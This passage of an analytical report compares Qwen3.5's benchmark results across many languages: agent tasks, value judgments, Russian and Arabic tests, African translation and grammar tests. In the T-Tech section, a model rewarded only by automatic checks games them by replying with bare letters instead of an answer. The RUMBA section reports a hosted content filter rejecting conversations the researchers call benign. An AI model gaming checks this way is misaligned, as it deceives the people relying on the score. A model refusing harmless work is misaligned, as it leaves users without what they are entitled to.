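| 397B-A17B | 31.6% | 9.2% | 22.4 | 1.52 |

For the smallest model, the log-odds are ln(0.178 / 0.822) = −1.53 in English and ln(0.030 / 0.970) = −3.48 in Hindi, a gap of 1.95. For the largest, they are −0.77 and −2.29, a gap of 1.52. From the smallest model to the largest, the gap widens by 7.6 percentage points but narrows by 0.43 in log-odds.

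Points behave this way because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Take two languages that always differ by 1.5 in log-odds:

| Stronger language | Weaker language | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 7.6 |
| 50% | 18.2% | 31.8 |
| 90% | 66.8% | 23.2 |
| 99% | 95.7% | 3.3 |

As the model improves, the gap in points first grows and then shrinks, even though the relation between the languages stays the same. The Qwen3.5 agents are in the upper part of this table and the maths models are in the lower part, so some widening in the first study and some narrowing in the second would appear even if model size had no effect on the gap.

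Measured in log-odds, the gap in agent results between English and the average of the other ten languages barely changes, from 0.70 for the smallest model to 0.69 for the largest. The drop of 0.43 for Hindi could be chance, because the smallest model completed only about 19 of the 640 Hindi tasks. The drop has a standard error of about 0.3 if we treat the tasks as independent.

The maths gap does narrow on both scales. Without reasoning, the four Qwen3.5 models give these gaps between English and the average of the other 14 languages:

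| Model | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 36.5 | 2.2 |
| 4B | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| 9B | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| 27B | 4.4 | 1.2 |

The studies still differ on the effect of model size, which helped weaker languages catch up on short maths problems but apparently not on long agent tasks. This may be because an agent has to get many steps right, and a small chance of misunderstanding at each step adds up. The studies also used different languages and kinds of models, so a firm explanation is impossible.

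Neither unit is better for every purpose. Log-odds help show whether a model's weakness in a language is specific to that language or part of a generally low score, but they become unstable near 100%, where ten more correct answers out of 2,000 can move them by 0.2. A person who wants an errand done cares about the success rate. Moving from the smallest to the largest model adds about 88 completed tasks out of 640 in English and 40 in Hindi. The Hindi gain is large in relative terms, but the agent still fails nine tasks out of ten.

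### Why Chinese trails English

The 397B model completed 16.2% of the agent tasks in Chinese, about half its English rate and less than in Turkish or Indonesian. This is surprising because its developer is a Chinese company that lists Chinese first among the languages of its enriched training data. A general weakness in Chinese is an unlikely explanation, since the 27B model scored 97.3% in Chinese and 98.0% in English on the maths problems, which native speakers had checked.

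Translation errors explain part of the result. In a task about events whose titles begin with "Research", the Chinese version used a word for a job title, so the agent searched for the wrong thing. In another, the phone labelled condominiums inconsistently, so a search could not find them all. A request to list cities "I booked a cab to" lost its "to" in Chinese, so the starting city seemed to count as well.

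Translation into Chinese can also remove a clue that a request is ambiguous. One task asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US" from a phone with two American contacts. The English singular implies that the user means only one of them, and Claude asked which. Chinese usually does not mark plurals, and Claude read the Chinese request as covering all American contacts and deleted both. A Chinese speaker who meant only one person might well have phrased the request more clearly than the translation did.

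Caciolai and colleagues estimated the effect of such problems only for Claude Opus 4.7. Across all ten languages, they attributed 55% of its gap to the model's mistakes, 35% to translation defects and 10% to grading errors. If the same shares applied to Qwen3.5 in Chinese, just over half of its 15-point gap would come from the model's mistakes. The true share could be quite different, since a weaker agent makes more mistakes and translation quality varies by language.

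Kimi 2.6, also from a Chinese developer, has the same unexpected weakness in Chinese. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, it completed 48.6% in English and 36.7% in Chinese on one attempt. This suggests that the two models' weakness may have a common cause, such as the translated tasks or training that teaches tool use mainly in English.

The writing system may add to the difficulty. The largest model scored lowest in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, the only three languages in the test that don't use the Latin alphabet. The researchers found that agents often entered names into tools without accounting for the different forms a name can take.

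Long tasks in these languages also hit the limit on how much text a model can process. Up to 20% of the open-weight models' runs in Chinese, 34% in Japanese and 44% in Hindi stopped early for this reason. The researchers reran the affected runs with a higher limit and scored them again, so the limit probably explains little of the final gap.

### Judging values in 14 languages

Value judgments depend more on culture than maths problems and agent tasks do, since the correct outcomes of those are mostly the same everywhere. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests these judgments with X-Value, a set of 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages about public issues such as migration and religious freedom. For each pair, a model decides whether the values in the answer are appropriate.

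The questions came from sites such as Reddit, Zhihu and the Indonesian forum Kaskus. For each question, the researchers collected or generated an ordinary answer and had a model without safety restrictions write a riskier one. They selected the final pairs from more than 40,000 candidates.

Human annotators labelled each pair in two stages. They first decided whether the issue was global or regional and whether there was a broadly accepted position on it. If there was, a good answer had to uphold that position and not excuse wrongdoing. If people reasonably disagreed, a good answer had to include the main viewpoints and respect local law and culture. In the second stage, the annotators applied these rules and checked each sentence for false facts, insults, dangerous advice and inappropriate use of sensitive examples, and one failed check made the whole answer inappropriate.

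Five language models then reviewed the answers that had passed. If at least four objected to an answer, the annotators checked it again. One of the five was Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus, and most of the researchers work at Alibaba. The labels may therefore lean slightly towards the judgments of Qwen models, although no single model could trigger a recheck on its own.

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 70.25% over the 14 languages, where random guessing would score 50%. Its best and worst languages were 13.14 points apart, and English was not the best. Larger Qwen3.5 models generally did better than smaller ones.

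The result for English differs from those on maths and agent tasks, but X-Value's questions are not the same in every language. English speakers on Reddit may raise issues that are harder to judge than those on another site, so a high score in a language may only mean that its examples were easy.

The labels may also follow different standards. Annotators are instructed to consider local law and sensitivities on disputed issues, so the same answer could be appropriate in one country and inappropriate in another. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro play people from ten national backgrounds and judge 500 pairs. The Arab and German characters agreed on fewer than 70%. This result reflects one model's portrayal of national differences, which may not match what people in those countries think. A model that scores poorly in Arabic on X-Value might understand Arabic well but apply a standard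 the annotators rejected.

Chance also accounts for some of the spread. If the pairs are divided evenly, each language has about 340, and a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If a model were equally good in all 14 languages, its best and worst scores would still typically differ by 8 or 9 points. The observed gap of 13 points suggests some real variation between languages, but much less than 13 points.

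## Tests written for one language: Russian and Arabic

Tests in Russian and Arabic measure how well Qwen3.5 handles widely spoken, long-supported languages when the questions reflect their speakers' lives. They can't measure quality in the added languages, because Qwen models have supported Russian and Arabic since at least Qwen2.5. In each language, Qwen3.5 reasons well but often knows less about local law, customs and schoolwork than models built for that language.

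### What translated tests miss

A translated test mostly covers facts that matter in the country where the original was written. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on its newest model, the Russian internet company Yandex gives this as a reason for creating its own tests. Two of its questions would be unlikely to appear in a test translated from English. One asks which character in Turgenev's novel *Fathers and Sons* believes one cannot live without principles. The other lists five names of peoples, including Khanty, Ostyaks and Evenks, and asks which do not refer to the same people as the rest.

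Russian word endings cause a different problem. A script can check the English instruction "use the word *book* three times" by searching for "book". The Russian word for "book", *kniga*, has nine common forms, including *knigu*, *knigoy* and *knigami*, so a script that searches for only one will reject correct answers. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) lists word forms, free word order and punctuation among the reasons developers cannot reuse English checks unchanged in Russian.

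Translation can also make the questions clumsy. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Arabic versions of two English programming tests and changed the wording of 453 of the 542 problems. Some changes only made the Arabic more natural, but others clarified the task, for instance by stating whether a range includes its last number. A model good at both Arabic and programming could have failed a problem because of its original Arabic wording.

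### Yandex's comparison in Russian

Yandex compared its new base model with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and other open base models. The Yandex and Qwen models both use about 3 billion parameters per token, but Yandex's has 80 billion in total, more than twice as many as Qwen's. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | Qwen3.5 35B | AliceAI 80B | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 284B |
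|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian language | 42.9 | 74.2 | 44.0 | 67.7 |
| Literature | 51.8 | 73.8 | 55.8 | 69.1 |
| History | 65.9 | 82.0 | 70.2 | 76.9 |
| School maths | 80.0 | 79.3 | 69.7 | 76.3 |
| University maths | 69.9 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| Medicine | 59.0 | 63.6 | 42.3 | 60.7 |
| Law | 27.9 | 49.6 | 24.3 | 40.5 |
| Short facts (WikiWebFacts) | 62.4 | 86.5 | 72.8 | 83.2 |
| Harder facts (HardMultiQA) | 47.2 | 67.9 | 54.5 | 65.4 |
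| English trivia (TriviaQA) | 71.4 | 79.0 | 89.8 | 89.4 |

All the tests except the last are in Russian. The first five use assignments that people had brought to Alice, Yandex's AI assistant. For medicine and law, experts looked for mistakes in several models' answers and wrote questions about them. A second expert answered each question without seeing the first expert's answer, and a third settled disagreements. This process corrected about 20% of the original reference answers.

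Qwen3.5 matches Yandex's model in maths, so its Russian is good enough to follow a problem. It trails by 4.6 points in medicine, where much of the knowledge is the same everywhere, and by 21.7 points in law, which differs from country to country.

The largest gap, 31.3 points, is in Russian as a school subject. On the grammar test MultiBLiMP, the same Qwen3.5 base model averaged 97.9% across seven languages with very large amounts of text, including Russian. So a model can match verbs to their subjects almost perfectly and still fail more than half of the Russian assignments that people ask for help with.

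#### Size or lack of Russian?

Models with fewer parameters usually store fewer facts in any language, and Qwen3.5 is the smallest in the comparison. It also comes last in English trivia, 7.6 points behind Yandex's model. Its deficit on short Russian facts is much larger, at 24.1 points, so size alone is unlikely to explain it.

Qwen3.5 does relatively well in Russian compared with Nemotron, a much larger model from the American company Nvidia. Nemotron beats it by 18.4 points in English trivia but by only 10.4 on short Russian facts, and loses to it in medicine and law. DeepSeek's model, a general model from China, does much better than Qwen3.5 in school Russian, scoring 67.7%, though it has about eight times as many total parameters.

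Yandex also tested the effect of data alone by training versions of its model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, with the same architecture and settings. Switching to a newer data mixture raised the law score from 38.0% to 44.7% and the HardMultiQA score from 51.2% to 56.1%. Even the version trained on the older mixture beat Qwen3.5 on both tests. Alibaba had already used about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, so Qwen3.5 probably needs more Russian material of the right kind rather than just more training. But the test versions may have had more total parameters, which would also help with facts.

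#### How far to trust a competitor

Yandex competes with Alibaba and created most of these tests. It used them while developing its model, so it could choose the data and settings that scored best on them, an advantage Qwen's developers did not have. The topics also came from Alice users, for whom Yandex designs its models.

Some of Yandex's choices reduce the bias. It removed training text that overlapped with the school and university questions. In medicine and law, it favoured topics on which its own model made significant errors. It has also published WikiWebFacts and HardMultiQA, so outsiders can rerun those two comparisons, which makes their scores more trustworthy than those from tests that only Yandex can run.

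The comparison covers a fairly small base model without web search. Yandex notes that search makes many of the WikiWebFacts questions much easier. Qwen3.5-397B would probably answer more questions about Russia correctly, but Yandex did not test it.

#### A Russian model built on Qwen3

Yandex built its previous model, Alice AI LLM 235B, by training Qwen3-235B-A22B on several trillion more tokens, with an emphasis on Russian. The resulting base model scores 71.1% in school Russian and 46.5% in law, close to the scores of the new model that Yandex trained from scratch.

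Yandex did not publish the original Qwen3 model's scores on these tests, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The result still shows that a Qwen model can reach a high level of Russian knowledge after further training. However, few organisations can afford to train a model on several trillion more tokens, and most people will use Qwen3.5 as Alibaba released it.

### Changing the numbers in Russian maths problems

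On Multilingual GSM-Symbolic, the maths test built from templates, Qwen3.5-9B scored about seven points lower in Russian than in English. Enevoldsen and colleagues also found that, across all models, accuracy in Russian was 5.5 points lower (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 6.5) on variants with new names and numbers than on the original problems, the largest drop of any language. In English the drop was 1.7 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

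The size of the drop was not clearly related to how much a language's grammar differs from English. Russian word endings may still play a part. "Three apples" is *tri yabloka*, while "five apples" is *pyat yablok*, so a template that changes the number must also change the noun. Otherwise, the new problem contains a grammatical error that the original did not. Enevoldsen and colleagues did not test this explanation. The 5.5-point drop is also an average over models from several developers, so Qwen3.5's own drop could be larger or smaller.

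### Instructions and tools in Russian

T-Tech, a Russian company, needed a model it could run on its own computers. Tsymboi and colleagues there gave Qwen3-32B a tokenizer with more Cyrillic tokens and trained it further. Their model now handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications. They compared it with Qwen3, not Qwen3.5, so their results describe only the previous generation.

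Annotators created ruIFEval, a Russian test of instruction following, by translating the English test IFEval and adapting it where necessary. For example, an instruction to use a certain Latin letter a set number of times now specifies a Cyrillic letter. The team also adapted MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, and BFCLv3, a test of function calling, in which a model gives the name of a function and the values it needs so that another program can carry out a task.

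Here are the scores of two Qwen3 models without reasoning, in percent:

| Test | Qwen3-32B, English | Qwen3-32B, Russian | Qwen3-235B, English | Qwen3-235B, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (IFEval) | 77.7 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 80.3 |
| Long conversations (MultiChallenge) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 46.2 |
| Function calls (BFCLv3) | 63.1 | 54.0 | 72.1 | 64.4 |

Qwen3 already followed instructions about as well in Russian as in English, so Qwen3.5 had little gap to close. But Qwen3 did 8 to 9 points worse at function calls in Russian than in English. In T-Tech's own traffic, the models usually chose the right function but had trouble filling in its values in Russian.

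For example, a user might ask for a table *v Moskve* ("in Moscow") when the booking program lists the city as *Moskva*. The model has to change the ending while leaving the function and field names in English. Further training raised the 32B model's Russian score from 54.0% to 66.0%, so developers can fix much of this weakness.

T-Tech also had three annotators sort 2,500 responses from real use of its platform according to their main fault. In 37.9% of them, the model had broken an instruction, most often one about formatting. Another 5.0% had errors of "language preference", presumably replies in a language the user did not want. The platform ran several models, so these shares don't describe Qwen3 alone.

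A model can score high on following instructions without writing good Russian. At one stage, T-Tech rewarded a model only for passing automatic checks, and the model learned to write almost nothing. When asked a question about allergies and told to answer in lines whose first letters spelled "EXAMPLE", it replied with only those seven letters. This reply could pass the check without answering the question. T-Tech then added a second model that scored the quality of each response.

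### Long conversations in Russian

*RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models remember what a user has told them over many days. The benchmark has 85 Russian conversations, averaging about 340,000 characters each, and 1,543 questions about them. People wrote the user's side of each conversation, and GigaChat, a Russian model, wrote the replies. A question may depend on several days of conversation or on something the user has since corrected. If the user asked the assistant to forget a fact, the right answer is that the assistant has no such information.

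The researchers tried the hosted models Qwen3.5-Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus, but the provider's content filter rejected the conversations. They left both models out of the results, so RUMBA has no score for Qwen3.5. They say the conversations contain nothing offensive, but they don't say what triggered the filter. For a company planning a Russian assistant on the hosted service, the filter could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

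Running the open weights would avoid the provider's filter, but the longest conversation needs more than about 400,000 tokens, which exceeds the largest open Qwen3.5 model's standard limit of 262,144.

The seven models that received the full conversations did nearly as well in Russian as in English. GPT-5.4 answered 83.6% of the questions correctly in Russian and 84.0% in English, and no model scored more than 3.4 points lower in Russian. Small differences between the languages mean little, because different models graded the Russian and English answers and the English version is a machine translation that people only partly checked.

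### Cleaning the Arabic tests

AlQadi and colleagues, at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, built QIMMA (Arabic for "summit"), a ranking of open models, from 14 existing Arabic datasets. They chose material written in Arabic instead of translations, except for the programming tests. They cleaned the material before testing any models.

Two language models, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, first scored every question on ten criteria worth one point each, such as whether the text was readable and the listed answer correct. If either model gave a question fewer than seven points, or if their ratings differed greatly, native Arabic speakers reviewed it and made the final decision.

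The reviewers found questions with no correct option, answer keys that were wrong or empty, unreadable text, and references to tables that were missing. Some questions about culture treated stereotypes as facts, for example by attributing the same behaviour to a whole nation. These are the main tests in the ranking and the number of questions the team removed:

| Test | Subject | Original questions | Removed |
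|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | School exams and other subjects | 14,163 | 436 |
| GAT | Saudi aptitude test | 13,986 | 1 |
| FannOrFlop | Explaining poetry | 6,984 | 43 |
| MedAraBench | Medicine | 4,960 | 33 |
| ArabCulture | Customs in 13 countries | 3,482 | 7 |
| PalmX | Islamic and general culture | 3,001 | 25 |
| MizanQA | Moroccan law | 1,769 | 41 |
| AraTrust | Truthfulness, ethics and safety | 522 | 0 |
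| ArabLegalQA | Saudi law | 79 | 0 |

Outside programming, the team removed 588 questions, about 1% of the total, which is too few to change most scores much. Even in ArabicMMLU, which lost 3%, the cleaning could move a model's score by about three points at most. Scores on individual subjects can change far more, since some parts of ArabicMMLU lost more than 80% of their questions.

The cleaning may also have missed errors. People reviewed only the questions that the two models had flagged, so a mistake that neither model flagged would have stayed in the test.

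### Arabic scores by model size

QIMMA's overall score is the average of a model's scores on the 14 tests. It rises with size for most Qwen3.5 models:

| Qwen3.5 model | Average | Closest Qwen3 model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 33.0 | None tested | – |
| 9B | 56.3 | 8B | 39.4 |
| 27B | 59.7 | None tested | – |
| 35B-A3B | 58.9 | 30B-A3B | 41.1 |
| 122B-A10B | 64.8 | None tested | – |
| 397B-A17B | 68.1 | 235B-A22B | About 50.5 |

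The 397B model has the highest average of all 46 models, but its results on individual tests are more mixed. Jais-2-70B, in the last column below, is an open model built for Arabic.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Jais-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | 35.3 | 64.1 | 69.5 | 77.5 | 81.3 |
| GAT | 34.4 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 55.9 | 51.7 |
| PalmX | 32.2 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
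| ArabCulture | 34.5 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 61.8 | 83.2 |
| MizanQA | 44.9 | 55.3 | 65.2 | 73.4 | 71.8 |
| ArabLegalQA | 61.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 69.6 |
| MedAraBench | 25.0 | 38.9 | 37.9 | 48.0 | 50.9 |
| AraTrust | 52.7 | 78.0 | 86.6 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| FannOrFlop | 57.5 | 59.6 | 47.0 | 44.3 | 56.1 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 42.1 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 76.7 | 43.7 |

Qwen3.5-397B is about level with Jais on Islamic and general culture and slightly ahead on Moroccan law, but it is 21 points behind on the customs of particular countries. This resembles the Russian results, where Qwen3.5 was strong in maths and weak on local matters. However, ArabCulture is the test in which the reviewers found the most obvious stereotypes, so part of a high score may come from accepting generalisations about a country.

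The 397B model owes its overall lead to programming. Recalculating the averages without certain tests changes the order:

| Tests included | Qwen3.5-397B | Jais-2-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 68.1 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Without the two programming tests | 67.4 | 71.5 | 67.5 |
| Also without ArabLegalQA and FannOrFlop | 70.9 | 73.2 | 68.2 |

If programming is excluded, Jais leads and Qwen3.5-397B only ties with a much smaller Qwen model from two generations earlier. There are also problems with how QIMMA grades written answers. If ArabLegalQA and FannOrFlop, the two tests made up entirely of such answers, are also excluded, Qwen3.5 leads the older model by 2.7 points. The tests closest to Arabic customer service are therefore a better guide to choosing a model for that work than the overall ranking.

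### Why Qwen3 looks so weak in Arabic

From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B, the average rises by 17 points. Most of this jump probably comes from the way QIMMA scores post-trained models. On most multiple-choice tests, QIMMA counts the option the model finds most probable as its choice. As on MultiBLiMP, base models do better than post-trained ones when a test compares probabilities, and here the difference is much larger:

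| Model | ArabicMMLU | PalmX | Science and maths (3LM STEM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 66.6 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 35.3 | 32.2 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, base | 64.5 | 71.6 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, post-trained | 53.6 | 55.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | 71.5 | 79.7 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | 62.7 | 74.4 | 83.9 |

Post-training is unlikely to have erased two-thirds of what Qwen3-8B knew about science. The post-trained model may assign its probability to the start of a longer reply instead of the answer options, which would make comparing the options unreliable. On ArabCulture, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b all scored exactly 34.50%, probably because all three always chose the same option, whatever the question.

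Qwen3-235B scored 37.2% on ArabicMMLU under this method. AlQadi and colleagues had chosen the model to check the Arabic questions because of its strong Arabic, so a score this low almost certainly underestimates its knowledge.

The base models give a fairer comparison of the generations. Qwen3.5-4B has half as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and scores within about three points of it on the three tests above, but 10 points lower on the Saudi aptitude test. Qwen3.5 seems to contain more Arabic knowledge for its size, but the improvement is much smaller than the 17-point jump suggests.

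### Written answers in Arabic

Three of the tests include written answers in Arabic: ArabLegalQA, on Saudi law; FannOrFlop, on poetry; and MedArabiQ, a medical test that also has multiple-choice questions. QIMMA grades the written answers with BERTScore, which uses a neural network trained on Arabic to measure how similar an answer is to a reference answer. BERTScore can match paraphrases but does not check whether a legal answer is correct.

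On ArabLegalQA, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 66.6 and Qwen3.5-397B only 54.9. The smallest model is very unlikely to know more Saudi law than the largest, especially since it scored far lower on Moroccan law. The larger model may have lost points for writing longer answers or phrasing them differently from the reference. The test also has only 79 questions.

FannOrFlop requires a model to explain each verse in a fixed format. Fanar-1-9B, a model built for Arabic, scored 0.02, most likely because it did not follow the format. The 397B model scored 44.3, below the 59.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, but formatting could also explain this gap, so it is weak evidence that the larger model writes worse Arabic.

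The published averages also do not separate Standard Arabic from the regional dialects on Alibaba's list. Qwen3.5 scores well on Moroccan law, but a Moroccan user cannot tell from these averages whether it writes natural Moroccan Arabic.

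## Tests in languages with little written material

Qwen3.5 has improved on Qwen3 in several languages with little written material, but its quality in them varies widely and is often low. Even the 122B model translates African languages worse than a 2022 translation program with about 1% as many parameters. On the grammar test MultiBLiMP, scores in Komi-Zyrian, a language of northern Russia, rose from near chance with Qwen3 to 82% with Qwen3.5, but they stayed near chance in Erzya and Moksha, two other minority languages of Russia.

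No public list of the 201 languages and dialects exists, so the best guide to which were added is the list for Qwen3. Any language missing from that list is a possible addition.

A small Qwen3.5 model translates badly in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. In Komi-Zyrian, Qwen3.5 is much better than Qwen3 but still gets almost one sentence pair in five wrong. The studies discussed here contain no scores for letters or stories written in Fijian, so they don't show whether Qwen3.5 writes them well.

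### Translation in 19 African languages

*TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (Gritta, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) tested translation between English and 19 languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Only Afrikaans and Swahili were on the Qwen3 list. The other 17 include Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Zulu, Amharic, Lingala and Wolof, so this is probably the best evidence on the Niger-Congo languages Alibaba says it added.

The researchers scored the English translations with SSA-COMET, a neural network built for African languages that predicts human ratings and gives scores from 0 to 1. They also had the models translate directly between Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Zulu and Amharic, in all 20 directions. The second column gives the scores for these translations in chrF++, the 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation. The sentences for both columns come from BOUQuET, a collection that linguists assembled for testing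 translation.

| Model | To and from English (SSA-COMET) | Between African languages (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.534 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.572 | 29.8 |
| TranslateGemma-27B | 0.568 | 31.9 |
| NLLB-1.3B | 0.613 | 32.8 |
| NLLB-3.3B | 0.618 | 33.3 |
| AfriSLM-0.8B | 0.622 | 28.6 |
| AfriSLM-4B | 0.639 | 36.7 |

NLLB ("No Language Left Behind") is a 2022 program that Meta built only for translation. TranslateGemma is a version of Google's Gemma trained for translation. The AfriSLM models are the researchers' own.

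Small Qwen3.5 models do far worse. In translation between African languages, the 0.8B model scores 5.3, the 2B model 7.4 and the 4B model 10.9. Translations that have so little in common with the human version are usually of no practical use, so a small Qwen3.5 model running on a phone or laptop is not reliable for translating Hausa into Zulu.

Qwen3.5 is still an improvement on Qwen3. On Flores-200, another collection of professionally translated sentences, Gritta and colleagues report a chrF++ score of 30.6 for Qwen3.5-4B and 17.4 for Qwen3-4B. They built their own models on Qwen3.5 because they found it the strongest of the general-purpose families they tried.

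When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B further, it improved most in languages where it had started with low scores, such as Oromo, Malagasy, Lingala, Tswana and Zulu, and less in Afrikaans, where it was already fairly good.

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes a similar ranking on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages. Models do best at translation with Swahili and poorly with Yoruba and Wolof. Translating into African languages is also harder for them than the other six tasks, such as identifying a text's topic.

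#### How far to trust the comparison

Gritta and colleagues work at Tether AI Research and are promoting their own models. They also used SSA-COMET to help choose their training data, which could inflate their models' scores on that metric. This bias does not affect the comparison between Qwen3.5 and NLLB, however, because neither was trained on that data.

The wording of the prompt made little difference. With three different prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 44.7 and 45.6 on chrF++ across ten language pairs. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning, so the results describe translations made without it.

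The larger weakness is that no speakers of these languages rated the translations. The quality-scoring programs were also not trained on some of the 19 languages. An SSA-COMET score of 0.57 therefore shows that Qwen3.5 trails NLLB, but not whether a Yoruba speaker would find a translated letter acceptable.

### What a small model needs to catch up

AfriSLM-0.8B, a Qwen3.5 model with further training, beats Qwen3.5-122B in translation between English and African languages, although the larger model has about 150 times as many parameters. AfriSLM-0.8B is slightly behind on chrF++ in translation between African languages. Qwen3.5's weakness in these languages is therefore more likely due to a lack of suitable training data than to a lack of parameters.

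Gritta and colleagues collected about 352,000 good-quality, human-translated sentence pairs, but training on them brought only a modest improvement. They got much better results by translating millions of web texts with NLLB-3.3B and keeping the highest-scoring translations. The final set contained about 32 billion tokens.

This training also helped with some languages it did not include, such as Sepedi, Bambara and Akan. But translation in Asian and European languages deteriorated sharply when the training included no extra material in them. Adding 24 million examples in 38 of these languages prevented most of the decline. The trained models also lost Qwen3.5's ability to reason step by step, because the training data contained no examples of it.

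A developer can therefore turn a small Qwen3.5 model into a useful translator for Yoruba, but the version Alibaba offers for download does not translate as well. The method also requires an existing translation program and a fair amount of web text, and many smaller languages have neither.

### Grammar in languages missing from the Qwen3 list

Translation scores cover mainly large African languages. MultiBLiMP, which checks whether a model prefers the correct sentence of a pair, also reaches minority languages of Europe and Asia. In their results for individual languages, Chen and Jumelet include many that were missing from the Qwen3 list. These are scores for base models in percent, where guessing gives 50:

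| Language | Pairs | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komi-Zyrian | 320 | 52.8 | 53.8 | 82.2 |
| Livvi-Karelian | 190 | 60.5 | 63.7 | 82.6 |
| Upper Sorbian | 186 | 61.8 | 69.9 | 85.5 |
| Northern Kurdish | 544 | 59.7 | 75.9 | 89.9 |
| Northern Sami | 2,536 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Uyghur | 758 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 82.1 |
| Wolof | 705 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 89.8 |
| Breton | 260 | 53.5 | 90.8 | 96.5 |
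| Erzya | 464 | 56.0 | 53.9 | 56.9 |
| Kyrgyz | 185 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Moksha | 82 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| Amharic | 112 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Abkhaz | 40 | 52.5 | 80.0 | 42.5 |

The gains in the first five languages are too large to be chance. Qwen3.5 beats Gemma 4 31B in Komi-Zyrian (where Gemma scores 78.8%) and Upper Sorbian (78.0%), although Gemma has the higher average at every resource level. Alibaba may have found text in these languages that Google lacked or used less.

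Memorization could also explain the gain. MultiBLiMP takes its correct sentences from Universal Dependencies, a public collection. If those sentences were in Qwen3.5's training data, the model may score them higher because it memorized them. This matters more in Komi-Zyrian than in German, because a few hundred sentences are a much larger share of the available text. Testing the model on new sentences from Komi speakers would show how much of the gain comes from memorization.

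A high score does not always mean that a model knows the language. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, gets 96% in Kyrgyz, 90% in Amharic and 84% in Wolof, although none of these languages was on Alibaba's list. Many of the test pairs can probably be solved with shortcuts, such as preferring the more common verb form. Qwen3.5's 96% in Amharic is therefore weak evidence that it knows Amharic well. Its difference from Qwen3 there comes from a single pair.

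The Abkhaz result is even less reliable. The score falls from 32 correct pairs out of 40 to 17, but Qwen3.5's 0.8B model gets 30 right, far more than the 35B model. With so few pairs, the test may measure a preference for particular word forms more than knowledge of Abkhaz.

Among the post-trained Qwen3.5 models, the versions people chat with, larger models score higher. In Komi-Zyrian, the 0.8B model scores 55% and has learned hardly any of the grammar tested, while scores rise to 60% at 2B, 65% at 4B, 71% at 9B and 78% at 35B.

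### Maths in 18 less-tested languages

A model may choose the right verb ending in a language and still fail to follow a maths problem written in it. *PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) extended PolyMATH, the maths test from Qwen researchers, to 18 more languages. Most of them, including Hindi, Polish and Tatar, were on the Qwen3 list, but Amharic, Chuvash, Upper Sorbian and Lower Sorbian were not. Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia, has about a million speakers, and Lower Sorbian, spoken in eastern Germany, has about 7,000.

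Each language has 500 problems, 125 at each of four levels from school maths to olympiads. For every language, a native speaker with a degree in maths or computer science first chose the translation program and the source language that worked best. The Upper Sorbian problems, for example, were translated from German, and the Chuvash problems from Russian. Native speakers then checked the wording, the mathematical terms and the formulas. They checked the problems a second time for nearly half the languages.

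Machine translation quality still varies widely by language. The checkers revised 14 problems in Ukrainian, but 496 in Chuvash and all 500 in Kazakh and Uzbek.

#### Three ways of asking

The researchers used three prompts to find out where models go wrong:

| Condition | Language of the problem | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Target language | In the target language, with no rule about the language of reasoning |
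| English reasoning | Target language | Reason in English |
| Back-translation | English or another major language | In that language |

If a model understands Chuvash but reasons badly in it, the second prompt should help. If it cannot understand the problem, the third should help, provided the translation program translates the problem correctly. Neither prompt helped most models much. Hämmerl and colleagues found that scores rose more clearly with a model's general ability to follow instructions.

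#### Why Qwen3.5's scores are so low

PolyMATH counts harder problems more, and PluraMath uses the same weighting. These are the average scores with the base prompt:

| Model | Four major languages | 18 added test languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.2 | 15.7 |

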